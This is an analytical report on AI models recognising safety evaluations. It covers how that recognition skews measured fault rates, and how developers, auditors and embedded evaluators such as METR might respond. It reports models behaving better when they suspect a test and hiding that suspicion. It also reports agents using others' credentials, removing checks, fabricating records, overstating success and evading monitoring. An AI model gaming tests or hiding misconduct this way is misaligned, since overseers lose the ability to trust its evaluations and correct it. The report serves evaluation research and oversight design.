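In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals that nobody gave it. They noticed that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" in its reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that the researchers traced these remarks to part of o3's reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training.

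Over that stretch, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training had included no alignment tests. The rate stayed at zero in capability tests, so the model wasn't making the remark everywhere. The broader habit of reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen became more common in both kinds of test, and in at least one of them the total length of the reasoning hardly changed.

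Such remarks are hard to count. The model came to use words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it, which a judge model looking for the word "test" would have missed. The researchers found these words only after a lot of reading.

A model can also stop saying that it recognises a test, for good or bad reasons. One test pressures the model to falsify records of readings that exceed a limit. Between the end of capability training and o3's release, the share of samples with reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and the rate of misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing down that reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on how to tell the difference.

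Chinese models also recognise safety tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that they went from almost no recognition to nearly the American level within a few months. According to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the finding comes from a laboratory called Neo Research, and the models include Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

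### Recognition that it keeps to itself

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* quotes AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6 from the model's system card. Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but only 2.3 per cent of its interactions included a statement that it thought it was being tested, down from 11 per cent. A tester who counts only stated recognition could therefore underestimate recognition by a factor of more than 30. The gap doesn't prove concealment, because a model may be able to identify a test without having thought about it during the task.

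Researchers can also look for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. They record this activity on material from tests and from real use, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. They can then use the probe to check new runs. A probe can be wrong, since it may respond to something in the text, such as invented company names, that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. It also requires access to the model's internals, which most outside testers lack.

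*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a more elaborate method that Anthropic used for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that signs of recognition were connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

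Recognition that had no effect scores at most 5, so Mythos 5.2 may have recognised many more than 43 per cent of the audits. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious gap because, if the 43 per cent figure is right, recognition influenced the model in almost half of the audits on which its alignment rating partly rests. The scores also need the same validation as any other judge's.

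*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on another system card, makes a similar complaint about OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra scored better on alignment tests than its predecessor, but the commentary argues that because the model is highly aware of being tested, OpenAI should claim only that its score improved.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

In a 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. When they removed a model's remarks about being tested from its reasoning, the model acted covertly more often, as Hobbhahn of Apollo explains in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Some of the improvement in the study's main result may therefore exist only in tests. That result, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, was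 that special training cut covert actions from about 13 to 0.4 per cent in models such as o3.

Later researchers tried the reverse and told models that they were in a test. *WARP* covers 4,608 runs of six frontier web-browsing models on four published sets of prompt injections. When asked what the runs were for, the models classed more than half of the runs in every set as tests. In one set, DoomArena, the researchers then stated explicitly that the run was a test, to see whether this made the models harder to attack.

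peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task with a tempting shortcut, saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, so the result probably applies to both.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether OpenAI models working as agents respect warnings they come across during a task. They varied what they told the agents about the test's purpose.

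| Models and test | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, tempting shortcut | A line about a benchmark | Cheating fell from 34 to 7% |
| Fable 5.1, same shortcut | The same line | Cheating fell from 57 to 53% |
| Browsing agents, DoomArena | A statement that it was a test | Successful attacks fell by 10.9 points |
| Browsing agents, DoomArena | Text of equal length that didn't mention a test | No such fall |
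| OpenAI models, warnings | A statement that it was a test | No significant change |
| OpenAI models, warnings | The true purpose of the test | Much better results |
| OpenAI models, warnings | A false purpose | Much worse results |

The OpenAI results look inconsistent with the others, but this may be because telling the models that they were in a test added little. Infobae reports that they already wrote this in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts. They still had to guess the test's purpose. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent when they thought that they were supposed to resist a prompt injection, presumably because they took the warning for an attacker's text and ignored it.

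*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it interpreted a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it interpreted it as a test of its limits. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on what it infers the testers want.

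peralice calls the Fable result tentative, and it covers only one added line in one task, because such measurements are expensive. A second observation is just as worrying. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of the traps in a benchmark that peralice's group is building, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws. If that holds more widely, traps that look like traps will give newer models better marks than they deserve.

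Tests still find faults in models that recognise they are being tested. For example, OpenAI's auditing agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that were holding up their work and fabricating records without telling the user.

### What a fault rate of 0.1 per cent could mean

Suppose a model commits ten faults in 10,000 test runs, a rate of 0.1 per cent. If it recognised 80 per cent of the runs as tests and behaved well in all of those, the ten faults all came from the other 2,000 runs. Its fault rate in the runs it didn't recognise was therefore 0.5 per cent.

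More generally, write *a* for the share of runs that the model recognises, *g* for its fault rate in those runs and *u* for its fault rate in the rest. The test reports

*r* = *ag* + (1 − *a*)*u*

and if *g* is zero, *u* is *r* / (1 − *a*). The correction grows quickly as recognition approaches 100 per cent. It also weakens a test with no faults at all, because the 3/*n* limit on the fault rate should then count only the unrecognised runs.

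| Runs recognised as tests | Rate in unrecognised use if the test shows 0.1% | Upper limit after 10,000 runs with no faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| 95% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 10% | 3% |

If the model always said when it recognised a test, the tester could set those runs aside and count the faults in the others. But if it recognised the test in 80 per cent of runs and said so in only 2.3 per cent of all runs, the two figures reported for Opus 4.6, the tester would set aside only 230 of 10,000 runs. The tester would find ten faults in the remaining 9,770 and still report a rate of about 0.1 per cent. The transcripts would not show that the true rate was five times as high.

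Knowing that *a* is 80 per cent would not be enough to calculate the fault rate in unrecognised use either, because *g* may not be zero. If the model misreads what the testers want, as OpenAI's models did, all ten faults could come from recognised runs, and the rate in unrecognised use could be zero. The test result therefore fits any rate from zero to 0.5 per cent. If *a* is also unknown, the upper end could be far higher.

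Even if testers knew exactly which runs the model recognised as tests, relying only on the other runs would still be a problem. Scenarios with an obvious temptation are probably the easiest to recognise, so the unrecognised runs may be the ones that gave the model the least opportunity to misbehave.

### Building tests from real use

The most direct remedy is to make tests look like real work. A developer can take anonymised records of customers' sessions, replay them up to a chosen point and let the new model continue from there. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that the model may still notice it is being tested if the simulated tools give inconsistent replies. Connecting real tools would remove that clue, but the test would no longer be isolated and could harm people.

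Another method uses a classifier to check how realistic an audit is. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, reports that the version in Petri 2.0, an auditing tool, reduces recognition by 47.3 per cent, but this figure needs checking against the original report. If it is right, and means a proportional cut, a recognition rate of 80 per cent would fall to about 42 per cent. The test in the worked example would then show faults in about 0.29 per cent of runs instead of 0.1 per cent, still well short of 0.5 per cent.

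Testers may gain more from making the task plausible than from adding realistic detail. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, which studied open models with probes, found that recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked. A detailed company database won't help if no company would ask an AI agent to do the job. Removing instructions that told a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated recognition even in capable models, and this is an easy change for testers to try.

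Test results can also mislead when the model believes the test is real work. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that is tested on designing a company's security systems but will later do cybersecurity work in a different setting. Its behaviour in the test may be sincere and still be a poor guide to how it will behave in the real job.

The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* also suggests limiting what models learn about tests during training. This might slow the problem, but o3's ability to recognise alignment tests improved during training that included no such tests.

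### Comparing tests with real use

Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved in the test about warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did the right thing less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models also mentioned a test much less often in real use, in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of cases.

This is the best evidence so far on how much a test misrepresents a model, and here the test made the models look worse than they were. But the matching was approximate and the study covered only one kind of behaviour. The gap also differed between models, so a developer that corrected a new model's score by the average gap for its older models could easily be wrong by ten points or more.

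The larger obstacle during a waiting period is that the new model has hardly been used. Its exempt safety work is real work, though, so the developer could compare how the model behaves there with how it behaves in tests, but would first need a way to find faults in ordinary sessions. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, did this for 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe cases of overstating success and of evading monitoring, each in about 2 per cent of sessions. In one session, the agent reported that it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't convert. A few hundred sessions would be enough to detect faults that common, but not faults that occur once in 10,000 sessions.

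### Suppressing recognition inside the model

Researchers can check more thoroughly using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. They identify the internal activity that accompanies recognising the test, reduce it while the model runs, and repeat the test. If the model behaves worse, its first result depended on recognising the test.

Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longterm Wiki reports that stated recognition fell from 80 per cent to between 0 and 40 per cent, depending on what the researchers suppressed, and that misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to between 1 and 9 per cent. These figures also need checking against Anthropic's own account. If they are right, misaligned behaviour appeared in a test that had shown none, and the correction in the table would not have predicted it, because it leaves a rate of zero unchanged.

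Interfering with a model's internal activity may damage its judgement as well as its ability to recognise tests. Anthropic therefore made random changes for comparison, as commenters on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* discuss. One commenter expects future comparisons to use changes that reduce the model's performance as much as suppressing recognition does, which would be a much fairer control. Another notes that Anthropic did not repeat all its alignment tests with recognition suppressed. Repeating them would roughly double the computing needed, but a developer could do it within a short waiting period, unlike a study of how customers use the model.

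The check can detect only recognition that researchers know how to find. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also warn that training a model against its own stated reasoning, or against probes, may make recognition harder to detect without removing it. Developers should therefore keep these measurements out of training.

According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's evidence about Mythos 5.2 includes monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, outside testing and interpretability research. Using several kinds of evidence is sensible because each has a different weakness. But the model can recognise outside testers' tests just as it can Anthropic's, unless they look more like real work.

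### Whether tests written by people do better

No published study appears to have checked directly whether people write more convincing tests than models do, and the indirect evidence gives little reason to expect it. Anthropic has used scenarios written by people in its automated audits, with a model playing the users and tools, and its models still recognise many of them as tests. People can also write implausible tasks as easily as models can.

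Who wrote the test may matter less than who supplies the replies the tested model receives. When a human red-teamer uses the ordinary product, the conversation and the tools are real, so there are no simulated files to contradict each other. The model may still suspect a test because of what the person asks for.

A developer could run a fairly small experiment to find out whether the target recognises model-written tests more often than human-written ones, and whether the tools matter more than the author. People and a model would each write 100 scenarios about the same faults, and the developer would run each scenario once with simulated tools and once with working tools in a sealed sandbox. It would mix these 400 runs with a few hundred from real use and ask the target which were tests. If the developer has a probe, it could use that as a second measure. If the target recognised 50 per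 cent of the human-written tests and 80 per cent of the model-written ones, the human-written tests would provide two and a half times as many unrecognised runs for the same number of tests. If the tools affected recognition more than the author did, the developer would do better to spend its money on the sandbox.

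## Auditing exempt work and deciding when human testing is still required

A developer can run realistic tests with well-checked judges and still defeat the waiting period by training its next model on the results. An auditor therefore has to confirm afterwards that the exempt work was safety work. The auditor needs to know only whether the new model did what the exemption allows and where its outputs went, not whether the tests were any good.

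To establish either, the auditor needs a record of each job, because the team's statement of purpose isn't enough. The record has to be made while the job runs and stored where neither the team nor the model can change it.

### What the record should contain

The table shows the record for a hypothetical job in which a new model attacks a copy of itself during a 14-day wait. The last column lists what each entry can be checked against, because a record written only by the audited team proves little.

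| Entry | Example | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Model used | Exact version; training ended on day 0, clearance on day 2 | Training logs and the clearance decision |
| Purpose | Find programming tasks on which the target reports failed checks as passed | The test plan and the prompts |
| Computing power | 6,000 chip-hours | The usage log of the software that assigns chips to jobs |
| Data produced | 40,000 transcripts, 1,500 of them with a fault | File counts in storage |
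| Destination | The safety team's store; the 1,500 also went to the team repairing the target | Access and copying logs |
| Approval | A named safety lead, on day 2 | The sign-off system |

The entry for computing power helps the auditor find jobs that have no record. If the usage log shows that the new model used 100,000 chip-hours during the wait, and the records account for only 92,000, the developer has to explain the other 8,000. Without that total, a developer could document its safety tests perfectly and hide its capability research by not recording it.

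The date training ended matters because the wait starts then, often long before the public hears of the model. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026. An auditor who saw only released models would not have known to check them.

Purpose is the weakest entry in the record, since the same job can help both safety and capabilities. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note that existing data on automated AI research comes mainly from capability benchmarks, which may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. A record that stops when the job ends may not show this either. Three months later, the developer should add a list of every team that has used the results and what each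 used them for.

The logs also need protection from the models, because the log of a new model's jobs is nearly worthless if the model can edit it. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as critical to security, because the systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. One of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, and another later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found new vulnerabilities in both.

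### Test data in a training set

Suppose the job in the table finished on day 9, and the developer follows an output rule with a hold. The repair team may use the 1,500 faulty transcripts immediately, but nobody may train a successor on them until 14 days after the job finished, at the end of day 23. Some weeks later, the auditor gets a copy of the programming data that the developer has been using to train its next model since day 16.

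The auditor first searches this data for exact copies of the transcripts and finds 600. A second search, for long passages with the same wording, finds another 500 possible matches. The auditor reads 100 of these and finds that 80 are edited versions of the transcripts and the other 20 only quote the same public code. About 400 of the 500 are therefore probably real matches, so around 1,000 of the 1,500 transcripts have reached the training set.

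According to the copying logs, somebody on the repair team put the transcripts in a shared folder of difficult programming tasks on day 12, and the team training the next model collected everything in the folder on day 15. Nobody hid anything, and both teams may have thought they were following the rule.

The test was still safety work, and the repair team was entitled to the transcripts. The developer broke the rule by starting to train a successor on them eight days too early. The dates wouldn't matter under a permanent ban on such reuse. Under a purpose rule, the auditor would have to show that somebody had planned the reuse when the new model ran the test, and these logs contain no evidence of that.

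If the developer has a saved version of the next model from before day 16, it can remove the transcripts and train again from there. If that would cost too much, a regulator could add the eight days to the next model's own waiting period. The developer could also train two small models, one with the 1,000 transcripts and one without, and compare their programming scores. A clear difference would show that the leak had improved capabilities, but finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, because large models may learn more from the same data.

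This audit worked because the training data still contained text from the test. If the training team had used the judge's scores as rewards instead, the data might have contained none of that text, and the auditor would have had to read the training code and trace every score to its source. Planted markers, such as the name of an invented company in every task, make copied data easier to find, but a thorough rewrite removes them.

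### Who could check

The developer's own auditors have the access they need, but they work for the managers who want the next model. A government inspector would be more independent, but would need a legal right to see the logs and enough technical staff to trace data through a training system. An embedded evaluator is a compromise between the two.

Any auditor would struggle with the amount of work. Suppose a developer runs 2,000 exempt jobs during a wait, and tracing the outputs of one job takes a person half a day. Six people could trace 60 jobs in a working week. If they chose the 60 at random and found none mislabelled, then by the 3/*n* rule up to 5 per cent of the 2,000, or 100 jobs, could still be mislabelled. They should therefore also trace every job that produced a test environment, a trained attacker or a large dataset, and every job whose outputs left the safety team.

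Anthropic has given six METR employees this kind of role. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that six people can't audit a frontier developer, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with what they are given to read. He is right that they can't do a complete audit, but they can check a random sample and the riskiest jobs, as long as they choose the jobs themselves.

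### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has had two arrangements with Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and in October its embedded team began work. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the two are separate. The study is still the best public example of what an outsider with deep access can find out.

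METR saw measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area of training, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for future ones. It also interviewed the staff responsible. These details come from uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report. An auditor of exempt work would need much of the same material and the storage logs.

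METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing roughly twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused this. METR was much less sure how much of it came from AI. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought and they described individual speed rather than the company's.

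METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But further automation could speed up progress more than the figures suggest. METR found no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the obstacles changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it has little confidence in that conclusion. An auditor with less access might have stopped at one of the earlier views.

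Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted heavily. METR could still reveal that redactions had affected its findings, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR accepts that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. McCandlish defends the redactions by arguing that explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster.

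That defence is reasonable for a study of what makes research faster, because the evidence itself shows others how to speed up their research. It is weaker for an audit of exempt work. A competitor would learn almost nothing from "On day 15, the team training the next model collected 1,000 transcripts from a safety test", so a developer would need a better reason to redact it.

METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. No reader outside the company could have discovered this. But METR published the correction on 5 November, nearly three months after the report. An auditor who took that long would finish many weeks after a 14-day wait ended. For short waits,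 the auditor should be able to publish a brief verdict first and the analysis later.

The study measured how fast Anthropic was going. It did not test compliance with the exemption, and METR finished the study a month before the company announced its waiting period.

### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

The METR team embedded at Anthropic has company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing what they cover.

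Other evaluators get less access. At the lowest of three levels, where the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio started, an evaluator investigates a narrow topic and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An audit of exempt work on those terms would be of little use to the public, because the company could suppress a bad result.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for letting outsiders examine information privately and publish what they conclude. Anthropic wants to be accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information could help malicious people or competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. Because evaluators may also work for other developers, Anthropic is wary of leaks about architecture, though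 it will generally try to share such details with them after an internal review if there is a strong reason. The worry has some basis, since attackers stole a METR access key for public models earlier in 2026, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, whereas Anthropic chose its own evaluators and wrote the terms. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits the developers with doing good things and calls the assessors credible partners. But he argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. He attributes this to the trouble and expense of protecting intellectual property, even for a company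 that means well.

An auditor can trace transcripts from a test to a training set without knowing the model's architecture. Lacking access to customer data is a bigger handicap, because the developer might store test outputs with customer records or claim that suspicious training data came from customers. Anthropic could solve this by letting METR search those records and see only the matches.

Money can also weaken an evaluator's independence. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models, as METR's *Featured Research* discloses. Accenture, which Anthropic also named as an embedded evaluator, may do careful work, but it has more to lose than METR from finding a breach. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that the two companies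 already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

None of these arrangements lets an evaluator decide what counts as safety work, at least as the companies and the press have described them. Anthropic still decides that for its own trial. If an embedded evaluator reported that a job looked like capability research, Anthropic could reply that its definition allowed the job. Before the next wait begins, the company should publish the definition and let the evaluator rule on disputed jobs.

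### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act doesn't specify whether a person or a model should write the attacks. It also doesn't require outside testers, because its documentation rules refer to internal or external testing. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

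California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and report how far outside evaluators took part. It could apparently comply by reporting that none did. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, which he takes as a sign that a developer will submit one document to satisfy the law and actually follow another. He also doubts that anyone could set requirements for a risk report that an unwilling company would find hard to game.

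The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic says the companies that signed it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge does not specify how the checking should be done.

Neither the EU Act nor SB 53 specifically accepts or excludes automated tests, and the accord doesn't settle the matter either. The EU's phrase "state of the art" may come closest to settling it. As automated red-teaming improves, a developer that used only human attackers might struggle to meet that standard, and so might one that used an automated judge without measuring its errors. Anyone relying on an outside audit, whether under a state law such as Illinois' SB 315 or under the accord, should ask whether the auditor reran any tests or only read the developer's results, because an audit based only on those results will repeat any mistakes in them.

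### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before training frontier models. In his outline, Amodei similarly proposes a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally.

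Such an argument depends on every step being right. For example, someone might claim that a model can't help an amateur make a nerve agent because the model failed an automated test. That claim assumes that the test covered the difficult steps, the attacker model got the best out of the target, the judge recognised useful answers, and the target didn't hold back. If each assumption has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 66 per cent (0.9⁴). A safety case helps by making people write the assumptions down, so a reviewer can challenge the weakest.

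Reviewers do find weak steps in safety arguments. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. That doesn't mean the risk was high, but if the law had required a sound safety case, somebody would have had to decide whether Anthropic could continue.

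The AI Futures Project objects to making the pace of development depend on such decisions. Lifland would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research, and he disagrees with Amodei about how promising it is to block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. He supports letting the government block models, but given the state of the science, he expects the judgement to be contested every time. He also thinks people are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If so, for years a regulator would have to either reject safety cases for superintelligence or approve weak ones.

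A safety case written before training also has to rely on test evidence from earlier models, because the new one doesn't exist yet, and a sudden jump in ability would undermine that evidence. A limit on computing power doesn't require predicting a model's abilities, because an inspector can measure how much computing power a company has used. But that measurement doesn't show whether a finished model is dangerous. It therefore makes sense to control the pace of development with waiting periods or limits on computing power, and to use safety cases to decide how a developer may use an existing model.

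### Five claims and the evidence they need

Automated tests are good evidence for some safety claims and poor evidence for others. The table covers five claims a developer might make at the end of a waiting period.

| Claim | Automated evidence | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A known fault is fixed | Can suffice | Check the judge beforehand |
| A classifier resists known attacks | Can suffice for the attacks listed | Have specialists check the judge, and confirm that the classifier is switched on wherever it should be |
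| A dangerous capability is absent | Must be confirmed by people | Choose hard enough tasks, try to get the model's best performance, and judge the results |
| No new kind of fault exists | Cannot settle it | Search without a list, and report how thorough the search was |
| The model is aligned | Cannot settle it | Read the most worrying transcripts, study real use, and keep monitoring |

**When a known fault has been fixed,** the tester has a specific fault to look for and attacks that used to work. If 500 prompts once got a model to write ransomware, the tester can rerun them on the repaired model, then add several thousand new ones from an attacker not used in the repair. The new prompts are needed because the model may have learned to refuse only the original 500. People don't need to read all the results if they have recently measured how often the judge misses this fault. They should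 still read the replies if software can't check them and a single failure would be very serious.

For a classifier, the evidence is similar, but a good test score doesn't show that the classifier protects the product. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A tester should therefore regularly send some known attacks through every route that customers and staff use. Software can do all of this, but for biology and chemistry, specialists have to check the judge first.

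Human specialists should check any claim that a dangerous capability is absent, because a model that fails a test may lack the skill, or may have lacked a tool, misunderstood the task or held back. They should look at where the model failed and help it past small obstacles, as a competent criminal would. For biological weapons, they could also compare how well people complete a harmless stand-in task with and without the model.

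Automated tests can also become too easy to support this claim. According to the same account of the August report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic kept its rating for that risk at "low", but with noticeably less confidence.

No test, whoever runs it, can establish that no new kind of fault exists. A developer can instead claim that a search of a stated size found none, and report what share of planted faults the same search caught. That share gives readers some idea of how much to expect from the search.

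Alignment is the hardest claim to verify, because it covers what the model would do in untested situations and when it doesn't suspect a test. Human and automated tests are still worth running, since either can show that a model is misaligned, and a single well-documented case of sabotage should outweigh thousands of clean transcripts.

A developer that needs a decision can replace the claim "the model is aligned" with a narrower one that evidence could refute. For example, it could claim that the model never disabled a safety check in 5,000 sessions of real internal work, which people or a validated monitor had reviewed. If the sessions were independent and the review missed nothing, the true share of such sessions in which the model disables a safety check would be below about 0.06 per cent. This might justify more internal work of the same kind under the same monitoring, but not letting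 the model train its successor unsupervised.
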